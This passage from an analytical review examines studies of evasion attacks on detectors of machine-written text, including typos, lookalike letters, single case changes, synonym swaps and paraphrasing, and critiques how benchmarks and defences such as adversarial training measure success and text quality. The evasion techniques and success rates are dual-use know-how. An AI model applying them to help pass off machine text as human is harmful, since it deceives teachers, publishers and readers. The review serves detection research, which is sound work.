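They made the human-written articles false, for example by swapping the two parties in a sentence or changing the numbers, and expected the detectors to switch from "human" to "machine". The detectors seldom did. Even at the highest setting, changing the numbers altered fewer than 0.3% of either detector's labels. This is good evidence that a detector of machine writing can't serve as a fact checker, but it isn't evidence of an adversarial weakness, because a person still wrote nearly all of the words and "human" is arguably still the right label.

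The edits to machine-written articles are closer to an evasion attack. Bhat and Parthasarathy split long sentences, removed some definite articles, replaced forms such as "that's" with "that is", and reformatted paragraphs. When they modified a quarter of the words, Grover detected 23% of the articles and OpenAI's detector 18%. At the highest level of modification, Grover detected 6% and OpenAI's detector 1%.

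They state that these edits preserve the meaning, which is plausible, but they report no check. One of their example pairs has "in the crypto world" in one version and "in crypto world" in the other, so some edits probably harmed the grammar. Of the falsified human articles they read, about 5% had kept their original meaning after two of the kinds of edit, and about 5% of those with altered sentiment contained odd phrases, such as "he stay in place to the mall". These figures are weak evidence about the machine-written articles, which are the ones an attacker would want to pass off as human.

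Stiff and Johansson used DeepWordBug to search for effective typos, with a maximum edit distance of 30. They attacked 1,000 machine-written answers in the style of Yahoo Answers and 1,000 machine-written Yelp reviews.

| | Yahoo answers | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised before the attack | 67.9% | 87.4% |
| Recognised after the attack | 0.4% | 6.9% |
| Attack success rate | 99.4% | 92.1% |
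| Words changed | 5.6% | 4.3% |
| Queries per text | 57 | 221 |

Many of the altered texts also evaded detectors that the attack had not used. A smaller version of OpenAI's detector detected 74.3% of the Yelp reviews before the attack and 24.0% after it. For a version with extra training on social media posts and news, the rate fell from 90.4% to 48.7%. An attacker can therefore prepare texts with a public detector and use them against a private one, though with less success.

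The typos amount to roughly two words in a typical answer and six in a typical review. Reviewers often make mistakes, so these might well go unnoticed, but Stiff and Johansson didn't examine them. They did check the language models' original texts, each spending about ten minutes on every file of samples, and they used perplexity and a repetition test to find poor news articles. They did this because an attacker would discard texts with obvious defects, and including those texts would make detection look easier than it is. The same argument applies to texts that DeepWordBug has spoiled.

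### Every possible single edit

In 2021, a team from RMIT University and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group tested how small a change could make Grover misclassify an article. They reasoned that published news contains few mistakes, so an attacker would edit an article as little as possible to keep readers from questioning it. They therefore allowed only one edit per article, but tried it in every possible place.

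The team first ran Grover's largest detector on 12,000 articles, including 4,000 written by Grover, and it correctly identified 3,751 of those 4,000. The team took the 100 with the highest scores, all above 0.49, where 0.5 is the maximum score for "machine". They made four kinds of edit: changing the case of one letter, replacing one letter with a Greek or Cyrillic lookalike, deleting one space, or misspelling one word. Each edit produced a separate version of the article, and Grover labelled every version.

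| Edit | Versions tested | Versions labelled human | Articles with at least one such version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of case | 212,224 | 2.0% | 96% |
| Lookalike letter | 157,532 | 4.4% | 97% |
| Deleted space | 46,036 | 3.1% | 85% |
| Misspelling | 43,789 | 9.8% | 94% |

Grover seems very robust when judged by the percentage of versions, which is the chance that a single edit, chosen blindly, changes the label. It seems very fragile when judged by the percentage of articles, which is the chance that an attacker who can try every edit finds at least one that works.

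An average article had 2,122 possible changes of case, and about 43 of them (2%) misled Grover. An attacker needs only one that works, and would need about 48 attempts on average to find it by trying the changes to such an article in random order. With misspellings, about ten attempts would be enough.

Suppose each of *n* possible edits worked with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one worked would be

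P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For deleted spaces, *q* is 3.14% and *n* averages 460, which gives a chance of more than 99.999% that at least one deletion succeeds. Yet 15 of the 100 articles were still classified as "machine" whichever space the team deleted. The successful edits must therefore have been concentrated in certain articles, while others had few or none. A query budget based on the average would be too small for the harder articles.

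The percentage of versions roughly measures general robustness, since an accidental typo lands in an arbitrary place. A newspaper needs this lower figure if it wants to know whether stray typos will disturb its detector. If it expects deliberate evasion, it needs the higher figure, the percentage of articles, which measures adversarial robustness.

A single letter can have such a large effect because of how Grover divides words into tokens. It treats "hospital" as one token but splits "hospItal" into "hosp", "It" and "al", which have little to do with hospitals. The team tracked Grover's score word by word through each article. In one article, changing "that" to "thaT" lowered the score by 0.98 at that word, from near the maximum for "machine" to near the opposite end of the scale. In samples of 500 versions for each outcome and kind of edit, the score moved by an average of 0.74 at the edited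 word when the label changed and by 0.14 when it didn't.

About 20% of the successful edits were to the words "that", "the" and "to". These words are very common, which gave the team more chances to edit them, so this doesn't prove that Grover was especially sensitive to them.

Allowing only one edit limits in advance how much an attack can harm the text's quality. An average article had about 460 words, estimated from its number of spaces, and an edit changed only one or two of them. The other sentences kept their facts and style, so no similarity score was needed to measure how much of the article survived. An attack that misspelled 5% of the words would have put about 23 mistakes in the same article.

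The limit restricts the number of edits but not their importance, so some damage is still possible. Deleting a space can turn "now here" into "nowhere", and changing one letter's case can turn "Polish" into "polish". Readers might also find "thaT" more suspicious than an ordinary typo, but the team didn't test this with readers. Even so, one such edit is very unlikely to make a whole news article useless. The high success rates are therefore stronger evidence of usable attacks than similar rates in studies that allowed many edits.

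These results apply only to the 100 selected articles. The team didn't attack the other articles Grover recognised, which would probably have been easier to disguise, since Grover was very confident about the selected ones.

### Statistical features and a score for quality

Only one of these early studies scored the quality of the attacked texts. The experiment first appeared as a conference paper in 2022 and is included in Crothers's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models* (2024). Crothers had also co-written the survey that used the example of a phishing email full of typos.

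The experiment compared three sets of features, the numbers used to describe each text to the classifier. The classifier was always a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two groups of training examples.

The statistical set had only ten numbers. Some measured how well a text followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. Others counted clichés, idioms and archaic phrases. Crothers added two standard readability measures, the Gunning fog index and the Flesch index, and these had the most weight in the classifier.

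The neural set consisted of 1,024 numbers that RoBERTa produces for each text. Unlike OpenAI's detector, this RoBERTa wasn't fine-tuned to recognise machine writing, so it was much less accurate. The third set combined the other two.

The classifiers' accuracy on text from a medium-sized GPT-2 was 70% with the statistical features, 77% with the RoBERTa features and 80% with both. Their accuracy fell to between 57% and 60% on text from the much larger GPT-3, when guessing would give 50%, so they would have been of little use against the next generation of language models even without an attack.

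Crothers then attacked 200 randomly chosen texts, some by people and some by GPT-2, with TextFooler and DeepWordBug. Both attacks used the classifier's scores but not its weights. The aim was to make the classifier mistake machine-written texts for human-written ones and vice versa. The numbers of texts below are calculated from the accuracies in the thesis.

| Features | Attack | Correct before | Correct after | Success rate | ΔMAUVE |
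|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | TextFooler | 156 | 6 | 96.2% | −0.0115 |
| Statistical | TextFooler | 141 | 119 | 15.6% | −0.0947 |
| Both | TextFooler | 162 | 117 | 27.8% | −0.0364 |
| RoBERTa | DeepWordBug | 156 | 60 | 61.5% | – |
| Statistical | DeepWordBug | 141 | 136 | 3.5% | – |
| Both | DeepWordBug | 162 | 149 | 8.0% | – |

Adding the statistical features to the RoBERTa features cut TextFooler's success rate from 96.2% to 27.8% and raised the classifier's accuracy before the attack. The differences are much too large to be due to chance, even in a sample of only 200 texts.

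The formula for the Gunning fog index suggests why:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

If an attack replaces three short words in a 400-word text with long ones, the percentage of long words rises by 0.75 points and the index by 0.3. Swapping two letters in a word normally changes neither. Joining sentences so that their average length rises from 20 words to 25 raises the index by 2, but TextFooler and DeepWordBug never do this. An attacker who knew about the statistical features could edit the sentences instead, much as Bhat and Parthasarathy did when they split long ones. Resistance to TextFooler may therefore be weak evidence that the features would resist an attack designed for them. Crothers acknowledges that the experiment covered only a few attacks, and that defending against a language model that rewords whole sentences may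 require different features.

### Did the robust features force worse text?

ΔMAUVE is the change in how closely a collection of texts resembles human writing. It was negative for all three sets of features, and the drop was about eight times as large for the statistical features as for the RoBERTa features. Crothers concludes that attacks that succeed against the statistical classifier produce lower-quality text, which people would find more suspicious and harder to understand.

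TextFooler keeps replacing words until the label changes, so it could well replace more of them when a classifier is harder to fool. A defence with this effect would block most attacks and lower the quality of the texts that get through. But the ΔMAUVE scores are weak evidence for the effect. They cover only successful attacks, so they describe different sets of texts, 150 with the RoBERTa features and 22 with the statistical features.

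A made-up example shows how this could produce the same pattern. Suppose that 22 of the 150 texts are short news items that lose 10 points each on a quality scale, because every odd word stands out. The other 128 are long articles that lose half a point each, so the average loss is 1.9 points. If the same edits mislead the statistical classifier only on the 22 short items, the average loss among the texts that mislead it is 10 points. The classifier appears to force attackers to produce much worse text, although no text has become worse. MAUVE isn't an average over individual texts, but the choice of texts can affect it in the same way.

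The 22 texts may instead have been so close to the classifier's boundary that a couple of replacements were enough. The number of words TextFooler changed would help settle this, but the thesis doesn't report it. A fairer comparison would use only the texts on which TextFooler succeeded with both sets of features, comparing the two altered versions of each. There are at most 22 such texts.

The samples were also very small for MAUVE, and smaller than the table suggests. Crothers calculated the scores only from texts that GPT-2 had written, whereas the 22 successes may include human-written ones. To get more items, Crothers used individual sentences, but these are far shorter than the texts that Pillutla and colleagues recommend for MAUVE. Averaging each result over ten trials reduced the random variation in the calculation, but every trial used the same few texts. The thesis doesn't report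 how much the ten results varied. It also gives only the changes in the scores, so we can't tell whether a fall of 0.0947 was from 0.95 or from 0.20.

Crothers gives no ΔMAUVE for DeepWordBug's misspellings, explaining that the attack succeeded too rarely. That is true of its five successes against the statistical features and 13 against both feature sets together, but it succeeded 96 times against the RoBERTa features, more than four times the number of TextFooler successes behind the largest ΔMAUVE. The only early study with a quality score therefore has none for misspellings, the kind of damage in Crothers's own example of a phishing email full of typos.

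ΔMAUVE also can't detect a false statement in a fluent sentence. In one of the thesis's examples, TextFooler made a machine-written sentence look human by changing where a man grew up from "Mississippi" to "Biloxi". The new sentence is grammatical and natural, but it makes a more specific claim, since Biloxi is a city in Mississippi. Crothers's example of poor quality is a different sentence, in which "scheduled to take place" became "scheduled to adopt place". That sentence wasn't among the texts used to compute the ΔMAUVE scores, because a person wrote it and TextFooler made it look machine-written.

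The statistical features gave better protection from these two attacks because they blocked more attempts, and the gap is large enough that this comparison doesn't depend on ΔMAUVE. Even if all 22 successful attacks against the statistical features produced usable texts, the 150 against the RoBERTa features would have produced more, as long as at least about 15% of those texts were usable.

### Human ratings of a different kind of text

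The experiment's stated aims included testing how attacks affect human judgement of quality, but it used ΔMAUVE instead of asking readers to judge the attacked texts. A later chapter of the thesis reports human ratings, but they are of song lyrics that no attack had altered.

For that study, Crothers had the language model BLOOM write Chinese song lyrics at five values of a setting called *p*. At each step, the model chose from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities added up to *p*, so a higher *p* allowed more unusual words. A total of 152 reviewers rated samples of the lyrics for coherence, creativity and how much they liked them.

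As *p* increased from 0.80 to 0.95, MAUVE and the creativity ratings rose together. At 0.99, MAUVE rose from 0.269 to its highest value, 0.293, but the ratings for creativity and liking fell sharply. Unusual words had made the lyrics less coherent. Crothers concludes that MAUVE can't fully replace human evaluation of creative writing.

The reviewers were an imperfect standard too, since they gave mostly high ratings and their agreement on individual samples was no better than chance. Chinese lyrics also differ greatly from English web text. Still, MAUVE rose by 0.024 where readers found the quality clearly worse, and that rise is about twice the 0.0115 fall for texts that misled the RoBERTa features. We can't tell from such a small fall whether readers would have found those texts better, worse or the same.

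The thesis is inconsistent about how much the experiment proved. In the conclusion, Crothers repeats that statistical features make an attacker's text less coherent. A page or two later, Crothers warns against assuming that an attack succeeded just because the label changed, and recommends further evaluating whether altered texts keep their meaning and stay legible.

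## What do tests of machine-text detectors since 2024 measure?

Crothers scored text quality with a single measure on small samples. Since 2024, researchers have built much larger tests that run the same attacks against many detectors. These tests measure detection similarly, usually by AUROC or the share of machine-written texts a detector catches at a fixed false positive rate. They differ far more in how they treat the quality of the attacked texts.

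### Damage at each strength of attack

*Stumbling Blocks* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 attacks on eight detectors. Four are metric-based, meaning they use a language model to compute a statistic for a text, such as the average probability of its words, without training on labelled examples. Three are trained classifiers, including OpenAI's. The eighth looks for a watermark, a statistical pattern that a language model can leave in its text. The attacks change characters, replace words, paraphrase sentences or alter how the language model produces the text. The attacker knows nothing about the detector and can't query it.

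Wang and colleagues ran most of the attacks at several strengths and measured the damage to the text at each one. They call this damage the attack's "budget", though it doesn't limit the attack. They measure it by edit distance for typos and lookalike letters, by BERTScore between the texts before and after the attack for synonyms and paraphrases, and by perplexity and MAUVE for attacks on the generation process.

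In news texts averaging about 120 tokens, two to six typos or lookalike letters were enough to push most detectors below chance. At the same BERTScore, a measure of similarity to the original text, replacing words misled the detectors more than paraphrasing sentences did. But BERTScore can miss a reversed meaning, so a faithful paraphrase and a text with several wrong words could get the same score.

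One attack weakened some detectors without measurably reducing text quality. Rewording the prompt given to GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, cut the AUROC of a detector trained on ChatGPT's answers from 0.88 to about 0.23. Perplexity fell slightly, and MAUVE rose from 0.944 to 0.963. But the attack backfired against OpenAI's detectors, raising their AUROC.

MAUVE is a doubtful measure of quality in this test. The test set has only about 500 texts of each kind, and most are shorter than Pillutla and colleagues recommend. Unaltered text from GPT-4 scored 0.483, compared with 0.944 for GPT-J, although GPT-4 writes much better. A well-written text can still differ from the human news articles used for comparison.

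The final leaderboard divides each detector's AUROC under attack by its AUROC without one, then averages the results over all attacks and strengths, so it doesn't show how much the text had to be damaged to mislead the detector. On average, metric-based detectors kept 59.6% of their AUROC and trained classifiers kept 89.6%. These percentages understate the harm, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 rather than zero. GLTR, which uses the average word probability, kept 48% of its original 0.84, or about 0.41, which is worse than guessing.

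Wang and colleagues report an overall drop of 35%, but the 11 entries on their leaderboard, which include several versions of some detectors, average a drop of 26%.

### A fixed number of edits

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, decided in advance how heavily each attack could edit a text. Their benchmark has more than six million texts, based on the output of 11 language models in eight genres. They tested 12 detectors, four of them commercial, against 11 attacks that use no information about the detector. The headline measure is the share of machine-written texts a detector catches when its threshold wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. These are some of the results:

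| Detector | No attack | Paraphrase | Synonyms | Misspellings | Lookalike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's (large version) | 56.7% | 72.9% | 79.4% | 39.5% | 21.3% |
| GLTR | 62.6% | 47.2% | 31.2% | 59.8% | 24.3% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 80.3% | 43.5% | 78.0% | 37.7% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% | 69.5% | 59.3% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 65.1% | 66.2% |
| Originality | 85.0% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 78.6% | 9.3% |

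No attack worked on every detector. Paraphrasing and swapping in synonyms made texts easier for OpenAI's detector and the commercial detector Originality to catch. Dugan and colleagues suggest that the older models used for these attacks, T5 and BERT, made the texts more like the detectors' training data. The wrong attack could therefore damage a text and make it easier to detect.

To control quality, Dugan and colleagues read through their attacked texts, as Dyrmishi and colleagues had recommended, and limited each attack to a share of its possible edits that they judged inconspicuous. The misspelling attack, for example, changes 20% of the words that appear on a list of common misspellings, and another attack changes the case of the first letter in 5% of tokens. The researchers also rejected a published synonym attack because its replacements were too easy to spot.

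The number of edits that the review set for each attack doesn't measure how much they damage the text. The synonym attack can replace up to half of a text's tokens, and readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study were often suspicious of texts with fewer changes than that. Some edits also do harm without being easy to notice, such as when an attack in RAID changes half of the digits in a text.

Detection also fell without any editing of the text. A repetition penalty, a setting that makes a language model less likely to reuse words, cut detectors' accuracy by up to 38 percentage points. The detector Binoculars compares how predictable a text is to two related language models. It caught all the news articles GPT-4 wrote by always choosing the most likely next word, but only 0.1% of those that Mistral, a smaller model, wrote with random word choice and a repetition penalty. An attack that only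 changes settings leaves no original text for comparison, so a researcher would have to judge the quality of each text on its own.

Other researchers now use RAID's texts to test new detectors. In *WaveDetect*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared their detector with six others on a held-out part of RAID, with the same 11 attacks. They measured AUROC and the share of machine-written texts caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Neither measures text quality, and their evaluation plan lists no other metrics, so the only stated control on quality is RAID's manual review.

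The results from Liu and colleagues show how much the choice of threshold matters. RADAR and Binoculars had nearly the same AUROC (0.83 and 0.84), but at the strict threshold, where 0.1% of human-written texts are wrongly flagged, RADAR caught 0.9% of the machine-written texts and Binoculars 35.8%. The WaveDetect version trained on attacked texts caught 54.7%. These rates may depend on very few human-written texts. Liu and colleagues held out 100 prompts for testing, and for each prompt RAID has one human-written original and 11 attacked versions of it. That makes 1,200 human-written texts, and 0.1% of those is about one.

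### Effectiveness, quality and computing cost

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TH-Bench*, set out to compare attacks rather than detectors. They ran six attacks against 13 detectors, using texts by 11 language models in 19 subject areas:

- Dipper is a model built for paraphrasing, and Recursion runs it five times in a row. Prompt asks a general language model, GPT-4o-mini, to rewrite the text.
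- RAFT and HMGC replace words. HMGC needs a substitute detector, which Zheng and colleagues trained either on texts like the ones under attack or, more realistically, on different ones.
- TOBLEND combines the output of several language models.

They measured the quality of the attacked texts in four ways: perplexity calculated with GPT-2, cosine similarity to the original calculated with a sentence encoder, ROUGE-L, and Flesch reading ease. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between. Flesch reading ease is higher for texts with shorter sentences and words. Perplexity and reading ease count as better the closer they are to the original's values. No people read the texts. The table gives the results for news articles in the style of Reuters, with an average AUROC calculated from the 13 values in the paper.

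| Attack | Average AUROC | Perplexity | Cosine similarity | ROUGE-L | Reading ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 17.7 | – | – | 48.9 |
| Dipper | 0.76 | 23.7 | 0.877 | 0.352 | 51.8 |
| Recursion | 0.58 | 96.6 | 0.416 | 0.088 | 67.9 |
| Prompt | 0.79 | 19.7 | 0.895 | 0.560 | 34.4 |
| RAFT | 0.79 | 27.5 | 0.985 | 0.962 | 48.5 |
| HMGC, similar training texts | 0.44 | 92.1 | 0.833 | 0.691 | 49.9 |
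| HMGC, different training texts | 0.81 | 20.2 | 0.990 | 0.991 | 48.8 |
| TOBLEND | 0.54 | 41.4 | 0.727 | 0.281 | 57.7 |

The results behind these averages varied widely between detectors. HMGC cut the AUROC of a detector based on average word probability from 0.81 to 0.02. But one classifier, a fine-tuned compact version of BERT, kept an AUROC of 0.99 or above against every attack on these articles, including those that damaged the text most.

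Zheng and colleagues conclude that an attack has to give up at least one of effectiveness, text quality and computational efficiency, a trade-off they call an "impossibility triangle". No attack in their comparison did best on all three. When they raised the share of words that RAFT replaces from 5% to 25%, the attack misled the detectors more, but took longer and damaged the text more.

The RAFT experiment shows a trade-off within one attack, but it doesn't rule out a different attack that does better on all three counts. The comparison between attacks isn't strong evidence for a necessary trade-off either, because some attacks reduced text quality or took more time with little benefit. In the table, Recursion does worse than HMGC with similar training texts on every measure. In a timing test, RAFT averaged 573 seconds per text and Prompt averaged 23, but they lowered the average AUROC by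 about the same amount.

Part of the trade-off also comes from the choice of measures. Eight of the 13 detectors score a text by how predictable it is to a language model. Evading them usually raises perplexity, which TH-Bench counts as a loss of text quality. In the seven attack rows of the table, average AUROC correlates more strongly with perplexity (−0.84) than with cosine similarity (0.58), although seven rows are too few to be conclusive.

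A modest rise in perplexity doesn't necessarily mean the text was damaged, since human-written texts in RAID averaged 21.2 when measured with the largest GPT-2, while GPT-4's averaged only 13.4. HMGC's 92.1 is far higher than either and probably reflects real damage.

TH-Bench contains evidence against a strict trade-off. Zheng and colleagues added quality limits to three of the attacks and report that the limits didn't make them less effective. Prompt and RAFT provide only weak evidence of this because they weren't very effective to begin with, but TOBLEND was much more effective. On science and engineering texts, the limits raised TOBLEND's cosine similarity from 0.65 to 0.74 and lowered its perplexity from 48.4 to 37.9. The average time per text rose only from 25.7 to 30.3 seconds. If TOBLEND did remain as effective, its original version damaged the texts more than it needed to. However,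 perplexity got worse on humanities texts, and a similarity of 0.74 is still low.

A second experiment supports a trade-off between text quality and computing time. Combining Dipper with RAFT had almost the same effect on the detectors as Dipper alone and raised cosine similarity from 0.77 to 0.89, but it increased the time from 47 to 210 seconds.

A text can be well written and still evade detectors, because detectors already label most good human writing as human. A student could, for example, pay a skilled writer to redo a machine-written essay from beginning to end. The resources needed to produce such a text automatically depend on the language models available. None of the six attacks tested in TH-Bench combined effective evasion, low computing requirements and undamaged text, but that result doesn't rule out an attack that does.

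### Thirty-six attacks and a quality audit

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Global Scalars*, present a new detector, NeuroStat, and a benchmark called MOSAIC to test it on. MOSAIC has 16,000 pairs of texts, each consisting of a text by a person and a language model's reworked version of it. The 36 types of attack fall into eight categories:

- mixing human and machine writing
- swapping synonyms to change how predictable the text is
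- translating through several languages
- polishing and paraphrasing
- asking the model to adopt a persona or avoid detection
- altering characters
- rewriting repeatedly
- imposing a specialised style or format

Six models rewrote the human texts: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.0, MiniMax-M2.7 and Kimi K2.5. Each text went to one model with one type of attack, which gives roughly 440 pairs per type. Most texts are 500 to 1,000 characters long, about one or two paragraphs. Li and colleagues also filtered the human originals by vocabulary, sentence length and punctuation, so the models started from tidy writing.

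Because people wrote the original texts, it isn't always clear what counts as evading the detector. If a model corrects a few phrases in a person's paragraph, or a text mixes human and machine sentences, a detector that labels the result "human" may be right. MOSAIC treats all the reworked texts as machine-written, so some of its successful attacks may not be true adversarial examples.

Li and colleagues checked the rewrites in a sample of 2,000 pairs. BERTScore ranged from 0.751 to 0.982 across attack types, and GPT-4o's ratings of how well the rewrites preserved meaning ranged from 4.0 to 4.9 out of 5. Three people also read 300 of the pairs. Li and colleagues report that at least 92% of the rewrites were fluent and on topic. The annotators' agreement was good for judgements of this kind, with a multi-rater κ of 0.71.

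The standard was fairly easy to meet, because a rewrite can be fluent and on topic even if it changes a date, drops a qualification or reverses a conclusion. The 300 pairs also included only about eight per attack type, too few to show whether some attacks do much more damage than others.

The audit also defines success generously, counting an attack as successful if it fools at least one of a group of leading detectors. By this standard, success rates ranged from 42.3% to 78.2% across attack types. The chance of fooling at least one detector grows with the size of the group. If ten detectors each independently missed 10% of the texts, about 65% of the texts (1 − 0.9¹⁰) would fool at least one. Real detectors tend to miss some of the same texts, which would lower the figure, but it could still be far above the rate for any one of them. The audit's success rate therefore doesn't show how often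 a student would get past the detector at a university that uses only one.

Li and colleagues report success and quality separately, so the share of texts that both fooled a detector and stayed fluent and on topic is unknown, but it can't be much lower than the success rate. If at most 8% of the rewrites failed the quality check, counting them as failed attacks would lower the overall success rate by at most eight percentage points, even if all of them had fooled a detector. By contrast, most of TextFooler's successes in Zhou and colleagues' study failed the human check, although that check was stricter because it tested whether the text had kept its meaning.

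On the full MOSAIC benchmark, the better version of NeuroStat had an AUROC of 0.83 over all the attacks, compared with 0.77 for the best existing detector, DetectAnyLLM. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, two metric-based detectors, were slightly worse than chance. It isn't clear how much the attacks contributed to these low scores, because MOSAIC has no matching set of unattacked machine-written texts. On another benchmark, Li and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of only about 0.55 to 0.57 on texts that models had polished or rewritten without trying to evade detection.

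Two of the simplest detectors in MOSAIC measure nearly the same thing, since one uses the probability of each word and the other uses its rank among the model's predictions. But their AUROCs add up to almost exactly 1 in every category, for example 0.306 and 0.699 for the synonym attacks. The most likely explanation is that one detector's scores were interpreted in the wrong direction. If so, at least some AUROCs below 0.5 may come from that error rather than from a failure to separate the two kinds of text.

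### The benchmarks compared

| Benchmark | Detectors | Attacks | Headline measure | Treatment of text quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stumbling Blocks*, by Wang and colleagues | 8 | 12 | AUROC as a share of its value without an attack | Edit distance, BERTScore, perplexity or MAUVE, depending on the attack |
| RAID, by Dugan and colleagues | 12 | 11 | Machine-written texts caught at a 5% false positive rate | Researchers read the texts and limited the number of edits |
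| TH-Bench, by Zheng and colleagues | 13 | 6 | AUROC | Perplexity, cosine similarity, ROUGE-L and reading ease for each attack |
| WaveDetect's test, by Liu and colleagues | 7 | 11, from RAID | AUROC, and texts caught at a 0.1% false positive rate | No measure in the evaluation plan |
| MOSAIC, by Li and colleagues | 13 | 36 | AUROC; in the audit, fooling at least one detector | BERTScore and GPT-4o on 2,000 pairs; three people on 300 |

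None of the headline measures counts only the texts that both evade a detector and meet a quality standard. *Stumbling Blocks* and TH-Bench come closest, because they report each attack's effect on detectors and its average damage to the text. But readers can't tell from an average whether the damaged texts were the ones that evaded detection.

### Rewriting by current language models

Rewriting with a general language model seems to do less damage than older ways of evading detectors. In TH-Bench, GPT-4o-mini's rewrites stayed closer to the original perplexity than Dipper's on all six datasets and had a higher cosine similarity on five, but they tended to make news articles and student essays harder to read. They also rarely evaded the detectors, so the comparison doesn't show that a newer model can get past a detector with less damage to the text.

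MOSAIC's results for newer models are more favourable to the attacker. The rewrites were nearly all fluent and on topic, and many evaded at least one detector. DetectAnyLLM had an AUROC of 0.75 in MOSAIC's polishing and paraphrasing category, against about 0.92 to 0.93 for ordinary polished or rewritten texts in the other benchmark. The two benchmarks use different texts and models, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the attacks, but it suggests that a rewrite can make detection noticeably harder without becoming clumsy.

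Attacks therefore probably reduce fluency less than they did when they relied on word replacement. The evidence is indirect, because no benchmark covered here compares old and new rewriting models on the same texts, against the same detectors and with the same readers. The models in MOSAIC also had an advantage over an attacker who starts from a machine-written draft, because they rewrote carefully selected human writing.

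It is harder to say whether attacks now do less damage to a text's meaning and usefulness. GPT-4o's ratings in MOSAIC suggest that the general meaning usually survived, but both those ratings and the annotators' check could miss a fluent paragraph that attributes an argument to the wrong philosopher. A teacher as practised as the experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study might also recognise a rewritten essay by its style, even if the university's detector had missed it.

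## Do defences stop attacks or make them damage the text more?

A defence can reduce the number of attacks that succeed, or it can force successful attacks to damage the text more, so that fewer of the texts are useful to the sender. The attack success rate measures only the first effect. Suppose students run 100 machine-written essays through an attack. A university's current detector misses 60 of them, and 45 of those are still good enough to hand in. Detector A would miss 25, of which 19 are good enough. Detector B would miss 50, but these would need so many edits to get past it that only 10 are good enough. The attack succeeds half as often against detector A as against detector B, but it leaves the students with nearly twice as many usable essays.

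### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training teaches a classifier with attacked texts that carry their correct labels. It repeats a short cycle:

1. Run an attack on a batch of training texts, using the classifier in its current state.
2. Give each attacked text the label of its original.
3. Calculate the classifier's loss on the originals and on the attacked versions.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce both losses, and go on to the next batch.

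For an original x, its attacked version x′ and the correct label c, the loss is

L = −ln P(c | x) − ln P(c | x′)

where P is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. If a detector gives "machine" a probability of 0.95 for an original essay and 0.10 for the attacked version, the two terms are 0.05 and 2.30. Nearly all of the loss comes from the attacked essay, so the adjustment mostly corrects that mistake. If the probability for the attacked essay rises to 0.60, its term falls to 0.51.

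In theory, the attack in the first step should find the permitted edit with the highest loss. But no attack can try every edit to a text, so the classifier trains on whatever edits the search finds. The search also requires a lot of computation. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) put the computation for full adversarial training at eight to ten times that of normal training. One variant reduces this by attacking the training texts once and adding the results to the training data. Another trains on clean texts first and on attacked texts only in the later rounds.

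### GREATER

*Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents GREATER, which trains a machine-text detector and an attack together, updating both at every step. The attack uses a substitute model to estimate which tokens matter most. It shifts those tokens' vectors in the direction that changes the substitute's output fastest, then looks for real tokens that fit the shifted vectors and have the same part of speech. It replaces tokens one at a time until the detector's label changes. It then tries restoring each original token in turn, and keeps the restoration if the label stays wrong.

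The detector is a version of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. These are some of the success rates with and without GREATER's training:

| Attack | Ordinary detector | GREATER's detector |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing with Dipper | 70.6% | 3.5% |
| PWWS | 61.5% | 5.9% |
| TextFooler | 72.3% | 6.1% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.5% | 5.7% |
| GREATER's own attack | 96.6% | 46.1% |

Training the detector only against GREATER's own attack also protected it well against other attacks. But GREATER's attack still succeeded almost half the time, which suggests that an attacker with a better search than TextFooler's could get many texts past the detector.

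Li and colleagues also varied the strength of the training attack, measured by the number of queries it could make. Paraphrasing beat the ordinary detector 70.6% of the time. Training against the weakest attack cut this to 10.80%, and training against the strongest cut it to 3.45%, so the weakest attack was enough to provide most of the protection. Updating the attack during training mattered more than strengthening it. When the detector trained on a fixed set of attacked texts instead, paraphrasing still succeeded 34% of the time after six rounds.

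These success rates cover only machine-written texts, so a detector that labelled every text "machine" would reduce them all to zero. Interpreting them requires a false positive rate, which the main comparison doesn't include. The headline claim also understates the detector's lead. Li and colleagues report an average success rate 0.67 percentage points lower than the best rival's, but their average covers all the attacks, while the rival's covers only those that don't query the detector. On the attacks that both detectors faced, the lead is 4.42 points.

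Li and colleagues report no text-quality figures for attacks that beat GREATER's detector, so it is unclear whether those attacks left worse text. They report the share of tokens changed, perplexity, embedding similarity and readability only for attacks on the ordinary detector and on GPTZero, a commercial detector.

The paper gives a theoretical reason to expect attacks on more robust detectors to damage the text more. The attack may change at most 30% of the tokens. If the search typically gets halfway to that limit before it succeeds, and the attack then restores half of the changed tokens, it changes 7.5% of the text (30% × ½ × ½). The measured figure against the ordinary detector was 7.26%, or about 45 tokens in a text of average length. Against a more robust detector, the search should get closer to the limit, and the attack should be able to restore fewer tokens. In the worst case,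 it would change about 187 tokens.

That is plausible, but both halves are assumptions, and the successful attacks might instead be on texts that needed few edits, as with Crothers's statistical classifier. The number of queries doesn't resolve this either. GREATER's attack averaged 63 queries against the ordinary detector and 191 against the trained one, but a failed attack uses queries without producing a usable text.

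Li and colleagues test this more directly by plotting attack success against the amount of damage an attack may do, measured by edit distance for character changes and BERTScore for paraphrases. For most of the attacks they plotted, the success rate against GREATER's detector stayed near zero at every level of damage, so an attacker gained little within that range by accepting a worse text. The plots are good evidence that the defence blocks those attacks, but they don't show what the few successful texts were like.

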